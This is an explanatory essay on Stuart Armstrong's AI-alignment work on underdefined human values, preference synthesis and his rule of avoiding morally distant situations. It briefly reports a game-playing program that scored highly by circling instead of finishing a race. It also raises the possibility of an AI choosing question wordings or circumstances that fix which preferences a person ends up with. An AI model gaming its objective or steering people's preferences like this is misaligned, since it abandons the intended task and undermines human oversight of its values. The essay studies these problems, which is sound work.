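# Stuart Armstrong on Underdefined Human Values and Preferences in Distant Situations

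## Why does Armstrong say that human values are underdefined?

Stuart Armstrong is a researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm. In posts written mostly in 2018 and 2019, while he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, he argued that people have no settled preferences about much of what such systems could bring about. This matters because an AI that acts on human values needs a specification of them that it can apply, and it will follow that specification even where it differs from what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that got a high score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course.

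Someone who notices a wrong score in a game can correct it because they know what it should have been. Armstrong thinks that for many larger questions nobody knows the right answer, because people have not yet formed the relevant values.

### Four ways in which values are messy

Armstrong had for some time described human values as "contradictory, underdefined, changeable, and manipulable" before distinguishing the four terms in *Defining the ways human values are messy* (Armstrong, 2018). Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as loving food and wanting to get thin. They are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion on something and the answer can differ greatly with the phrasing, such as whether a question mentions saving people or people dying. They are changeable because they shift, often predictably, under social pressure, with a new role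 in life, or with new information, whether from a novel or a news report. They are manipulable because a capable human or an advanced AI can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a chosen direction, as when a politician sways much of the electorate with one speech. Armstrong treats manipulability as a part of changeability that deserves its own emphasis.

Armstrong draws no sharp line between underdefined and contradictory values. A person who mildly likes press freedom and is mildly uneasy about foreign propaganda has underdefined values about foreign reporters. If both feelings grew into convictions, the same person would have contradictory values. In a September 2019 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, Armstrong said that the other three properties are relatively easy to deal with, but that underdefinition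 is not.

### The press-freedom survey

Armstrong's main evidence, in the earlier post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, is an American opinion survey from the early Cold War. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers asked the questions in the opposite order, 90% supported the American journalists and 73% supported the communist ones.

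Armstrong's figures are about right, but the date is slightly off. He speaks of Americans in 1950, which is the year of publication. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, date the experiment to 1948 and give 37% where Armstrong has 36%. They also note that when the survey researchers Schuman and Presser repeated it in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller than the 37-point swing of 1948. Question order does still affect answers on this subject. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested thirteen effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They included a version of this experiment with North Korea as the other country (teams outside the United States chose their own), and its effect was among the ten that replicated consistently.

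Nobody in the experiment answered the questions in both orders, so it didn't directly show whether any individual's answer would change. Still, if the two groups were alike, at least 37% of people would have answered the question about communist reporters differently if the order had been reversed. The rest may have had firm views, and Armstrong accepts that some did. He supposes that most people had mild commitments to both press freedom and nationalism, and that the first question made one of these more prominent in their minds. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer reflected their real values, and compares this to asking whether Argentina "really" won the 1986 football World Cup.

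Survey researchers have a more specific explanation. According to Stark and colleagues, many people accept a norm of evenhandedness, under which a right given to one side should also be given to its rival. People think of this norm when they have just demanded access for American reporters, but not when they hear only about communist reporters. If this is right, the 73% had thought about the matter more fully, so it might seem that we should trust their answer as the one that reflects people's real values.

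The norm of evenhandedness could raise or lower support for admitting reporters. Support for American reporters fell from 90% to 66% when the question about them came second. One can be evenhanded by admitting everybody or by keeping everybody out, and the order of the questions seems to have decided which many people chose. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, found in Schuman and Presser's later data that asking about communist reporters first reduced support for American ones only among people who opposed letting the communists in. Thinking about fairness made people's two answers consistent with each other but did not settle what the answers should be.

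Some political scientists hold a view similar to Armstrong's. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) discuss the same experiment and argue that most people have no ready-made attitudes as specific as survey questions require. Instead, people hold a mix of partly conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind at the moment. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions about relations with Russia and government services in January and June of 1980, only about half gave the same answer twice, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Other scholars, including Christopher Achen, reply that people do have stable "true attitudes" which vague questions measure badly. That could explain why a person's answers change between January and June. It explains the reporter experiment less well, because random errors should largely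 cancel out within each group, and one group came out 37 points above the other.

### Issues that do not exist yet

In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong argues that if people waver over a question they could have considered at leisure, they must be even less settled on questions nobody has posed. He illustrates this with a made-up dispute over whether FLOOBS may restrict the use of BLARGS. Unfamiliar disputes like this will arise because they always have. Richard the Lionheart's contemporaries did not worry about medical tort reform, and nobody today cares whether he and Philip Augustus of France failed in their feudal duties to each other. People try to fit a new issue into a moral framework they already have. Often several would fit, and mood, bias and group loyalty help determine which one people choose.

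In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong gives the example of a country that elects a dubious leader who begins to do very authoritarian things. The situation has features of both tyranny and the normal process of democracy, and citizens might see it as either. If it is tyranny, they should resist it; if it is normal democracy, they should endure it and work for the next election.

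Armstrong says that people have no preference here because they have never considered the situation, but that reason is not sufficient. Almost no one has considered whether they would like a meteorite to land on their kitchen, yet anyone could answer at once. A new situation leaves a preference undefined when it resembles two familiar ones that call for opposite responses, as the elected authoritarian does. This narrower claim is enough for his argument if such cases are common, and he expects them to become more common as the world becomes less familiar.

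### What behaviour cannot reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from what they do rather than what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observed choices alone are not enough to do this, so watching behavior does not avoid these problems.

They describe a person by a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every situation. Behind the policy stand two things nobody can observe. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, higher for what the person wants more, and a planner p turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the person's cleverness and bias built in. An explanation (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. The difficulty is that any reward function whatever fits, given a suitable planner. Take a man who accepts cake whenever someone offers it. There are at least three crude explanations:

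- He is perfectly rational. His reward function gives 1 to whatever he in fact does and 0 to everything else, and his planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- He is perfectly anti-rational. His reward function gives −1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, and his planner always picks the lowest.
- He wants nothing. His reward function is zero everywhere, and his planner produces the same behaviour for any reward function at all.

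All three predict every bite. More observation can't distinguish between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the complete policy.

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. In any explanation that fits, applying p to R gives π, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The three crude explanations each consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. A sensible explanation is longer because it must also record details such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Occam's razor therefore favours the crude explanations.

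A worse problem is that reversing the sign of the reward function and having the planner negate every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Even someone who already had the right account of a person could not use simplicity to choose it over one in which the person wants the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the crude explanations and the reversed one, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, and support this with evidence about how intricate human bias is and how much people disagree about what is rational.

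They propose adding normative assumptions, which are judgements about what counts as wanting and what counts as a mistake. No amount of observation can supply these. People share many of them, which is why they can usually tell that a man who shouts and throws punches is angry. They share fewer in borderline cases, such as whether someone's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. Armstrong replies by asking whether the person wants it to, and adds that they will probably decide this when sober.

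This result is different from the claim that values are underdefined. Armstrong and Mindermann's model assumes that the person has a reward function, which the observer can't recover from behaviour. That would be true even if the person's preferences were perfectly settled. The claim that values are underdefined is stronger, because it means that on some matters there is no settled preference to recover, even for an observer who could see everything in the person's head. The theorem doesn't support that claim. If anything, it makes the claim harder to establish, because answering a survey is also behaviour. One could suppose that every respondent in 1948 had a fixed opinion about communist reporters and a planner that misreported it after certain questions. To deny that they had a fixed opinion, one first has to decide what would count as having one.

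### What Armstrong counts as a preference

Armstrong looks for preferences inside people's mental models, the rough pictures they use when they think a choice through. He acknowledges that this is itself a normative assumption. The basic unit is the partial preference, which compares situations along one feature and holds the rest constant. In *Partial preferences and models*, his example is a person deciding whether to walk or run home. She may be thinking only of whether she will be in time to meet a friend. She ignores Sweden's GDP and the Voyager 2 space probe's distance from Earth, as long as they stay within the range she takes for granted. If Voyager 2 were about to land on her, she would take it into account and run. In symbols, if y⁺ is arriving on time, y⁻ is arriving late and z is everything in the background, then y⁺ with z is better than y⁻ with z for every ordinary z. Armstrong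 later replaced this formal version with a more general one but kept the idea.

On the same walk home, she also prefers not to look silly running down the street. If being on time matters more to her, her preference for punctuality has more weight, which is Armstrong's term for a preference's strength relative to her other partial preferences. She may also wish she cared less about looking silly. Armstrong calls this wish a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have or how much each should count.

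She associates "home" with her family, her bed, safety and the place where she keeps her things. Armstrong calls such a set of associated concepts a web of connotations. In ordinary life these things come together, so she never has to work out which of them she is hurrying towards. A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, with higher numbers for better worlds. It might assign 10 to the world where she arrives on time and composed, 8 to the one where she arrives on time and red in the face, and 3 to the one where she misses her friend. It ranks every pair of worlds, including those she has never thought about. Armstrong's later project, which he calls synthesis, is to build a utility function from partial preferences like hers, which leave some pairs unranked.

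In these terms, a person's values on some matter are underdefined when she has no partial preferences about it, or only weak ones that conflict. The wording of the question can then change the result.

### Is it only poor foresight?

A commenter called zulupineapple, writing under Armstrong's March 2018 post, thought this diagnosis was mistaken. He argued that people's values look vague because people are bad at predicting and evaluating consequences. He said that if he could live for some time in the world where he chose A and for some time in the world where he chose B, his preference between them would become much more certain and much harder to manipulate. In the same thread, he wrote that he had valued food above his weight until he grew fat and had health problems, and then changed his mind, as any sensible learner would. Armstrong replied about changeable values but did not answer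 the point about foresight.

This is a good point about many choices. Someone torn between two jobs may be unsure only because she doesn't know which one she would dread, and she could find out by working a month in each. The man who changed his mind about food presumably wanted to be healthy all along.

But the objection works only if the uncertainty is about consequences, and sometimes it isn't. Armstrong's mention of saving and dying alludes to a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Klein and colleagues also successfully replicated. In it, people are told that a disease will kill 600 people and are asked to choose between two programmes. One saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain programme when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the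 gamble when they are described in terms of deaths. They know all the consequences and all the odds. Living through both programmes would show them who died each time, but not whether a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people is worth giving up the certainty of saving 200.

The proposal also works only if the person still has the same standards after living both lives, whichever she lives first. Trying two lunches won't change her standards, but spending ten years in a religious order and ten years outside it probably will, because she would learn from each life what to admire and what to be ashamed of. She might well end up certain of her preference, as zulupineapple predicts. But if living the two decades in the reverse order would have made her equally certain of the opposite, then the experience produced her preference, and she did not have it beforehand.

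## What becomes of a preference in a situation far from ordinary life?

The Americans who wavered over communist reporters knew what a reporter was, but Armstrong expects more trouble in situations so unfamiliar that people's concepts stop fitting them. He calls these situations morally distant, and the distance has little to do with time, space or technology. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), he remarks that ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is, even for people living in China now. He doesn't say why, but the reason is easy to guess. *Star Wars* has talking aliens and ships that travel faster than light, yet its heroes love their friends and fight a tyrant, and a modern audience knows at once whose side to take. In ancient China, the law sometimes punished a criminal's relatives along with him. To understand such a case, a modern reader must first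 work out what people then thought a person was responsible for.

### How a web of connotations breaks

Armstrong's main example is a willing slave race, such as the Ood in the television series *Doctor Who*, whom one character describes as born to serve. In ordinary life slavery comes with violence, misery and a longing to be free. Someone who hates slavery has never had to say which of these she hates, because she has always seen them together. Members of a willing slave race are owned and serve others, but they don't long to be free. Her preference against slavery weakens in this case because some of the reasons for it are missing. Another of her reasons, respect for what other people want for themselves, may even favour leaving the slaves as they are.

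Some of her preferences survive. She still doesn't want to be a slave herself. She also knows what to do in the short term, because there is no point in freeing slaves who want to stay. Armstrong finds the same pattern in a scene by Douglas Adams, in which an animal that wants to be eaten recommends its own liver to diners. One diner says eating it would be heartless, and another answers that it is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten. Armstrong agrees with the second diner about the immediate choice.

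Her preferences about the longer term no longer settle what she should do. They leave open whether she should forcibly change the slaves' desires so that they want freedom and, if force is wrong, whether she could bring about the same change by gentle manipulation. Her love of freedom and her dislike of tampering with minds used to lead her to the same choices, but now they conflict.

Whether anyone should create a willing slave race in the first place is a much easier question. Armstrong quotes the hero of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction, who thinks that whoever made the house elves was unspeakably evil, but that this is no reason to deny the elves the drudgery they enjoy. Machines without consciousness could do the same work, and meat grown in a vat could replace the animal that wants to be eaten. Armstrong thinks both alternatives are better, and he bases his rule on this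 judgement.

### Preferences that rest on a false picture

A preference can also go wrong because the person is mistaken about the situation. In *Being wrong in ethics*, Armstrong considers a believer who longs to be in heaven singing God's praises. He assumes for the argument that there is no God, and invites religious readers to imagine the god of some other, mistaken religion instead. Armstrong thinks the believer's wish probably combines several preferences, though she may experience it as one. She thinks it good to be humble, values holiness, enjoys the ecstasy of worship, and feels that she owes God gratitude.

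Armstrong thinks humility and ecstasy can stay, because they don't depend on God's existence. If the believer feels gratitude only towards God, he considers that an error and would delete it. If she is grateful in general to those who made her who she is, such as parents and teachers, her preference is good, but she has also applied it to someone who doesn't exist. Holiness needs to be split further, perhaps into ritual, transcendence and spiritual experience. Armstrong warns that the word "holiness" has positive connotations that its components lack. He would give most weight to the components, while accepting that the believer does enjoy the feeling of holiness.

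The believer is also wrong to assume that she will be the same person in heaven, and would be wrong even if God existed. Nobody alive could praise anyone for eternity, or would enjoy it for more than a few hours, so heaven would have to alter her desires. Her sense of humour and her favourite films would no longer matter. Because she overlooks this change in herself, which is one of the biggest, she mistakes a morally distant situation for a close one.

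Armstrong finds a milder version of the fault in himself. He longs for a world where people spontaneously help one another, and he notices he has been assuming that such help would be as efficient as markets. Once he sees that it might not be, and still mildly wants that world, his preference is no longer wrong in this sense.

The method's weak point is its list of parts, which Armstrong drew up himself. A believer might object that she wants to praise God, and that humility and ecstasy are what she gets from doing so. On her account, little of the preference would remain without God. Dividing the preference into parts therefore involves another normative assumption.

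Even a person who makes no factual mistake may have a preference now that differs from the one she would have in the distant situation. Armstrong imagines a person, X, who is not poor, and compares three statements about how X would handle money in poverty:

- If X were poor, X would in fact put spending ahead of saving.
- X says now that, if poor, X would put saving ahead of spending.
- X says now that, if poor, X would ask a personal accountant for the best plan for poor people.

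Armstrong discounts the remark about the accountant because it rests on a false picture of poverty. One could still keep X's wish for good advice, using the method he applied to the believer. X's present belief in saving is a genuine meta-preference about a life X has not lived. But if an AI locked away X's money because of that belief, and X later became poor and needed a winter coat, X would be furious at a past self who had no idea what poverty was like.

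Armstrong objects to treating the preference X would have when poor as X's true preference, because X doesn't have that preference now and may never have it. The preference would also depend on how X became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and a bad investment could each leave X wanting different things. An AI that could influence X's fortunes could choose how X becomes poor, and so choose which preference it would then have to satisfy.

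Armstrong asks that synthesis reach an acceptable outcome whether it gives priority to what X thinks now or to what X would think then. He leaves open which should have priority and how to meet this requirement. He suggests that X might agree to freeze some preferences with the AI's partial guidance, but X would have to agree before knowing what poverty was like.

### The rule of avoidance

Because it is so hard to say what someone would want in a strange situation, Armstrong proposes avoiding such situations by default. When the web of connotations of a strong preference no longer holds together, preference synthesis automatically penalizes the situation and treats it, "initially at least", as bad.

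Armstrong concedes that this overrides the person to some extent, because she may never have wanted any such rule. He classes the rule as a meta-preference, added by the designers, about the outcome of synthesis. Her other preferences can outweigh it, as in his example of sexuality, where the old web of connotations no longer holds together. Many people have a meta-preference for respecting their own considered judgement here, and after reflection they may be quite happy with the new situation. Armstrong expects to feel the same about some future changes to the human condition that would worry him at first.

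The penalty does not apply to every world with uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers. If the copying loses so much that the uploads resemble the original people without quite being them, human flourishing may have ended without anyone noticing. Armstrong would avoid that world without first working out how human preferences apply to it. But he has no objection to a world with spaceships and uploads in which morality works as it does now, which he calls "today's world—with lasers!" The uploads there incur no penalty because people's concepts remain coherent.

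### The rule in a toy model

In *Toy model piece #3*, from August 2019, Armstrong applies the penalty to a numerical example. Worlds differ only in how many people are smiling, from 0 to 100, and whether they contain art or chocolate, which gives 202 possible worlds. If the AI does nothing, the world will have art and 45 smiling people. Armstrong counts a world as close if it has art and 40 to 50 smiling people, so 11 worlds are close and 191 are distant.

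The person's partial preference for more smiles covers only comparisons between close worlds. To add it to other preferences, Armstrong has to turn it into a utility function over all 202 worlds. He gives a close world with n smiling people a utility of n/5 − 9, which runs from −1 at 40 smiles to 1 at 50, and he gives every distant world 0. The result is awkward because it ranks close worlds against distant ones, although the person said nothing about distant worlds. The five close worlds with 46 to 50 smiles rank above every distant world, the default world with 45 ties with the distant worlds, and the five with 40 to 44 rank below them.

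Armstrong therefore adds the penalty as a second utility function, which gives each close world 1 and each distant world −11/191, or about −0.06. The fraction comes from his method for putting different preferences on a common scale, which he explains in *Toy model piece #2*. He shifts and stretches each utility function until its average over all worlds is 0 and its highest value is 1. The 11 close worlds add up to 11, so the 191 distant worlds must add up to −11. The last column of this table, which is not in Armstrong's post, counts the penalty twice.

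| World | Preference for smiles | Penalty | Total | Total with penalty doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 50 smiling | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Art, 45 smiling (default) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Art, 40 smiling | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any distant world | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Every close world now ranks above every distant one, but the worst close world scores only 0.06 higher than the best distant one. Armstrong calls this "a close-run thing".

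The margin shrinks when the model describes worlds in more detail. With these utility functions, it equals the number of close worlds divided by the number of distant ones. If we add ten more yes-or-no features and require a close world to have the usual value of each, there are 206,848 worlds, of which 11 are still close, and the margin falls to about 0.00005. It never reaches zero, but almost any further preference could outweigh it. Even in the original model, a preference for chocolate over art with 3% of the weight of the other two preferences would rank all the chocolate worlds above the worst close world.

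Doubling the penalty's weight widens the margin from 0.06 to about 1.12. The preference for chocolate would then need more than half the weight of the preference for smiles to have the same effect. Armstrong suggests putting the penalty on a different scale from the person's own preferences, since it is a tool of the synthesis. In *Toy model piece #5*, he concludes that adding up normalised utilities "fails" as a general way of combining partial preferences, so the exact figures shouldn't be relied on heavily.

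An AI that could bring about any world it liked would choose art and 50 smiles with or without the penalty. The margin matters when the better close worlds are out of reach, or when another preference favours a distant one. The model's boundary between close and distant worlds is also stipulated. A world of art with 50 smiles scores 2, and one more smile lowers the score to −0.06, even though that smile doesn't make anyone's concepts break down. The rule needs a way to tell when concepts do break down, and the model doesn't provide one.

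### Objections to the rule

One commenter on Armstrong's post thought the rule was "more of a theorem than an axiom". An AI that is good at maximising brings about whichever situation it rates highest, so it will produce a poor situation that it badly overrates. If it badly underrates a good one, people miss an opportunity.

Suppose an ordinary world is worth 10 and each of a hundred strange worlds is worth 5, but the AI has a one-in-twenty chance of overrating each strange world by 10. It is then more than 99% likely to overrate at least one, score it at 15, and choose it over the ordinary world. An AI that kept track of its own uncertainty would recognize that a score of 15 for a strange world was probably a mistake and lower it, without any special rule. Armstrong apparently replied that he would think about it, and when the commenter asked again four years later, he said he believed he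 agreed.

Armstrong may have conceded too much. The commenter's theorem justifies caution when people have values that are hard to know, because the AI could overestimate the right answer. But if a person has no settled preference about the strange worlds, there is no true value of 5 for the AI to mistake for 15, and caution still needs Armstrong's axiom.

The rule also favours the status quo, as Armstrong admits. He thinks that it is "better to be prudent rather than reckless" in defining values, and that any recklessness can wait until people act on those values. Another commenter tested this with the reversal heuristic, in which someone who opposes a change is asked whether they would also oppose the opposite change. The commenter imagined a world happier than ours, whose inhabitants get along perfectly and cannot conceive of liberty or prestige, and asked whether they should move to our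 world if we wouldn't move to theirs. The commenter at first concluded that such cases really are ambiguous and that some bias towards the status quo is justified, but later became less sure and worried that the rule would permit only changes that leave nobody worse off.

Armstrong answered that he is trying to capture a specific person's values at a specific time. From her perspective at that time, losing those values is a loss, even if she would not miss them afterwards. He added that the rule keeps her moral outlook fixed but lets the world change, including in ways that trade some of her values against others.

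This answers the worry about forbidding trade-offs, but it doesn't remove the bias. If someone had applied the rule to a typical European of 1900, it would have penalised present-day sexual morality, because the connotations that went together then no longer do. Armstrong's safeguard is the meta-preference for respecting one's own reflection, which he holds strongly. For a person who lacked it, the full penalty would apply.

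A third objection compares created willing slaves with a free man whom a wizard brainwashes into wanting to be a slave. Most people would say it is right to thwart the man's new wish, or even to change his mind back by force. Why, then, leave a created slave as he is? Armstrong replied that the brainwashed man used to have preferences about his own future self, which restoring him partly satisfies, while a created slave has no earlier self. The commenter pointed out that people also have preferences about their descendants and about other sentient beings, and asked why those preferences should count for less.

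In Armstrong's synthesis of one person's values, a woman's horror at a race of happy slaves is one of her partial preferences, and it counts for as much as she feels it does. The difficulty comes in combining her values with those of the slaves, who might outnumber her a million to one. Armstrong leaves that to a later stage.

### When avoidance is costly or impossible

In November 2021 Armstrong argued that morally underdefined situations can be disastrous, especially where a huge potential good comes with a huge potential harm. One of his examples is the repugnant conclusion. On the view that the best world is the one with the greatest total happiness, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, flourishing one. It would be terrible to create that vast population and only afterwards discover an argument against the view.

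He also returned to imperfect uploads, which could end death and perhaps most suffering. But the uploaded people might forget everything more than a year old and have to look up their own past in stored pictures and videos. Here too the avoidance rule has a drawback, because people who stay out of this world keep dying. Armstrong asks whether we would accept an extra 1% risk of human extinction to avoid such outcomes. Somebody has to decide how large the automatic penalty should be, and a penalty big enough to keep people safely out of the bad distant worlds will also keep them out of some good ones.

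Sometimes people cannot stay in a familiar situation. Armstrong's favourite historical example is Abraham Lincoln at the start of the American Civil War. The constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether a president could use force to prevent it. Lincoln claimed war powers, while his predecessor had held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could do nothing to stop it. A cautious president could not have avoided the question by waiting, because doing nothing was one of the disputed answers.

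Other researchers would have the AI ask for help. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut's research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a robot that has learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut wants the robot to notice that the situation is new, ask for help, and do something safe, such as nothing, until help arrives.

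Noticing that a situation is unfamiliar has turned out to be difficult for agents. Plaut's team studied this in CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always had a coin at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Plaut's team let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. The two best methods were simple. In one, the agent asked for help when it wasn't confident in any action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so a long attempt would eventually bring in the mentor. Plaut describes even these as moderately successful at best, and notes that the fixed-probability method works only because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. Noticing that "slavery"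 has lost some of its usual connotations will probably be even harder than noticing that a coin has moved.

A person whom an AI asks about willing slaves may have no opinion until she hears the question. The owner of the vase, by contrast, already knows whether she wants it broken, and the mentor in CoinRun already knows that the goal is the coin. If the person has no prior opinion, the wording the AI chooses could decide her answer, as in the survey about reporters.

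## How would the research agenda build a utility function from such preferences?

If the wording of a question can decide the answer, anyone who turns a person's answers into a utility function has to choose which wordings count and what to do when answers conflict. Armstrong tried to make these choices explicit in his Research Agenda v0.9, published in June 2019. Under the agenda, an AI does most of the inferring, but people must first supply the normative assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour.

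In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong divided the work into finding the pieces of one person's preferences and combining them. He said people mostly argue about how to combine the pieces, because they can see how that would work, but finding them matters more.

### Finding the pieces

The AI has to find partial preferences, and their weights, in the person's mental models. But a brain scan shows neurons, not concepts such as "rich" or "embarrassing", so someone has to work out what each pattern of activity stands for. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem, and Armstrong proposes to assign meanings by what the patterns predict. If a pattern means "rabbit", it should help predict when a rabbit is nearby or when the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a pattern labelled "hunger" turns up only when the person is having sex, the label is wrong. The meanings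 needn't be exact, because the concepts in a web of connotations usually occur together in ordinary life.

Most of a person's preferences aren't in her mind at any given moment. While she explains an idea, she isn't thinking about music, though she could say at once what she likes. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong therefore includes the preferences she would form if prompted by something like a friend's question or an item on television. The prompt can raise a question new to her, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. But it has to be short, because longer questioning could create the preferences it was meant to find, and it has to come before any other such prompt in the period under study, perhaps a week.

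There are far too many possible prompts to try, so the AI would have to estimate her reactions to most of them. A commenter asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force a choice that the person later rationalises. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both, but that rationalising doesn't matter here because nobody asks her all these questions. He expects the answers to contradict each other, though not at random, and thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative too.

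Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines someone pricing a small violin. Her hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and they change when the question mentions that the violin is handmade. One could take the average, or ask which time of day best represents her and whether she has a lasting love of handmade things. Her meta-preferences would bear on both questions. In practice, an AI without a good model of her brain could ask only one or two questions before her attitude to the violin changed. It would have to estimate her other answers from how she values other objects.

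Another commenter asked why later answers should be trusted less, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. Armstrong's caution makes most sense when the questioner has something to gain, as an AI would if it got credit for satisfying the values it found. Someone thinking about a violin by herself has no such questioner, and her tenth answer may well be better than her first. She might also have a meta-preference for believing whatever a long argument convinces her of. Armstrong is wary of giving that meta-preference full weight, because long arguments would then influence the result after all.

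In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong imagines that during the fire at Notre-Dame, ten firefighters could go in to save a supposed piece of the True Cross, with a 10% chance that all ten would die. He weighs the relic's history, the feelings of believers and the fact that firefighters accept such risks. He treats the gamble as roughly equivalent to one certain death, and decides against sending them in. He counts this as many partial preferences joined by reasoning, whereas the judgement that no mere object is worth a life would be a single partial preference.

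### Putting them together

Before combining the preferences, Armstrong gives less weight to those about extreme situations, where the person's concepts may not fit. If a concept no longer makes sense, he uses its connotations instead, as he did with holiness. Someone who wants "natural" products may really want healthy, traditional and non-polluting ones, and those terms still make sense in situations where "natural" doesn't.

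These preferences cover only a tiny part of what could happen, so a utility function could fit all of them and still be useless everywhere else. The AI therefore groups similar preferences and generalises each group to all possible worlds. For example, it groups a wish to see a film today with a particular friend alongside other preferences about films and company. It then has to decide whether the group covers a virtual reality in which the friend only seems to be in the next seat. Armstrong expects machine learning to do much of this grouping and generalising.

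Next, the AI puts the generalised preferences on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up. Armstrong thinks few preferences are completely opposed, so adding usually produces a compromise. An altruist with murderous tendencies, for example, could combine charity work with aggressive online games. Armstrong makes a partial exception for preferences about what sort of person to be, which he considers more fragile. By default he combines these with a smoothed minimum, so a large gain in one can't easily make up for the loss of another.

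Meta-preferences then change the weights. If a person wants both to be thin and to eat the cake in front of her, but wishes her long-term aims counted for more, the balance shifts towards being thin. But meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences. A vague wish to live by some formal standard need not outweigh strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences can also alter the method of synthesis, but the AI always starts from a default method so that it is sure to reach an answer. Without that default, a wish for simple values could keep reinforcing itself, because the wish is also simple.

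Finally, someone has to check that the result isn't a disaster. The inputs give some protection, since a strong preference against killing everyone will count heavily against any combination that leads to that outcome. Armstrong also wants the result to stay acceptable when the method changes slightly. In the interview he imagined a person divided between maximising total happiness and maximising average happiness. A powerful AI might build very different worlds for a 50–50 split and a 45–55 split, and each world might look very bad when judged by the other split. But the person hardly distinguishes between the two splits, so if one world is acceptable to her, the other should be too.

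Armstrong thinks a faithful synthesis of someone's preferences could still be a disaster, which may seem odd because there is no standard outside her preferences to judge it by. He says that some of people's concerns don't fit the format of partial preferences, and that designers can hold these back to test the finished product.

### Why a utility function, and why only an adequate one?

Armstrong doesn't think people have utility functions, but he wants to construct one for its stability, especially once people or machines can rewrite their own minds. Suppose a diner would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for chocolate mousse. She'll eventually notice the circle and stop, but where she stops depends on which offers came first. Armstrong expects similar pressures to push people towards consistency, and he would rather choose the result deliberately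 than leave it to the order of events. The function can be as complicated as necessary. For someone who cares only about keeping certain rules, it could give 1 to worlds where she keeps them all and 0 to the rest.

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong asks only for an adequate synthesis, not the best possible one. An adequate synthesis avoids outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it lets each strong value have a strong influence unless her other values oppose it. He is wary of elegance because even somebody who cares about nothing has perfectly consistent values, so the easiest way to make values consistent is to throw most of them away.

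Armstrong calls the resulting utility function constructed because he knows of no theory for discovering a person's one true utility function, and he thinks it is dangerous to assume that such a function exists. He later gave the example of ranking the *Star Wars* films. He had no such ranking in his head until he made it, and he would have made a different one in another mood, though *The Phantom Menace* would have ranked low either way.

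Armstrong gave his approach a little over a 10% chance of working, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would be very useful for other methods of making AI safe. One such method is to build an AI that has little impact on the world. Turning on an orange light and starting a nuclear war both have endless small effects, so the AI needs some knowledge of human preferences to tell which one counts as a large impact. It could need only a small part of what the full synthesis requires.

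### What simple adding got wrong

Armstrong tested the combining steps on small artificial examples and revised the method several times as a result. *Toy model piece #1* points out that his first definition of a partial preference, which compared only two values of a feature, can't express "the more people smile, the better", which ranks a series of worlds. He then tried general orderings, but they allowed too many odd structures. In *Toy model piece #4*, a partial preference links each world to one that differs only in the relevant feature, such as the same world with one fewer person. Repeating this step produces a chain of worlds from best to worst.

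The preference "more people is better" ranks idyllic villages in one chain and civilisations spread across the stars in another, but it gives no way to compare the two chains. Armstrong puts each chain on the same scale from worst to best. If villages have at most a thousand people and civilisations at most a trillion, an extra villager then counts a billion times as much as an extra citizen of a civilisation. Someone could easily prefer larger populations without accepting that ratio.

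*Toy model piece #5* shows why Armstrong gave up simply adding utility functions together. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, each with weight 1. Each preference adds ½ to the score of the better outcome and subtracts ½ from that of the worse one, so A scores ½, B scores 0 and C scores −½, and the gap between A and C is 1. If she also prefers A to C with weight 1, the gap grows to 2, even though the first two preferences already implied the third.

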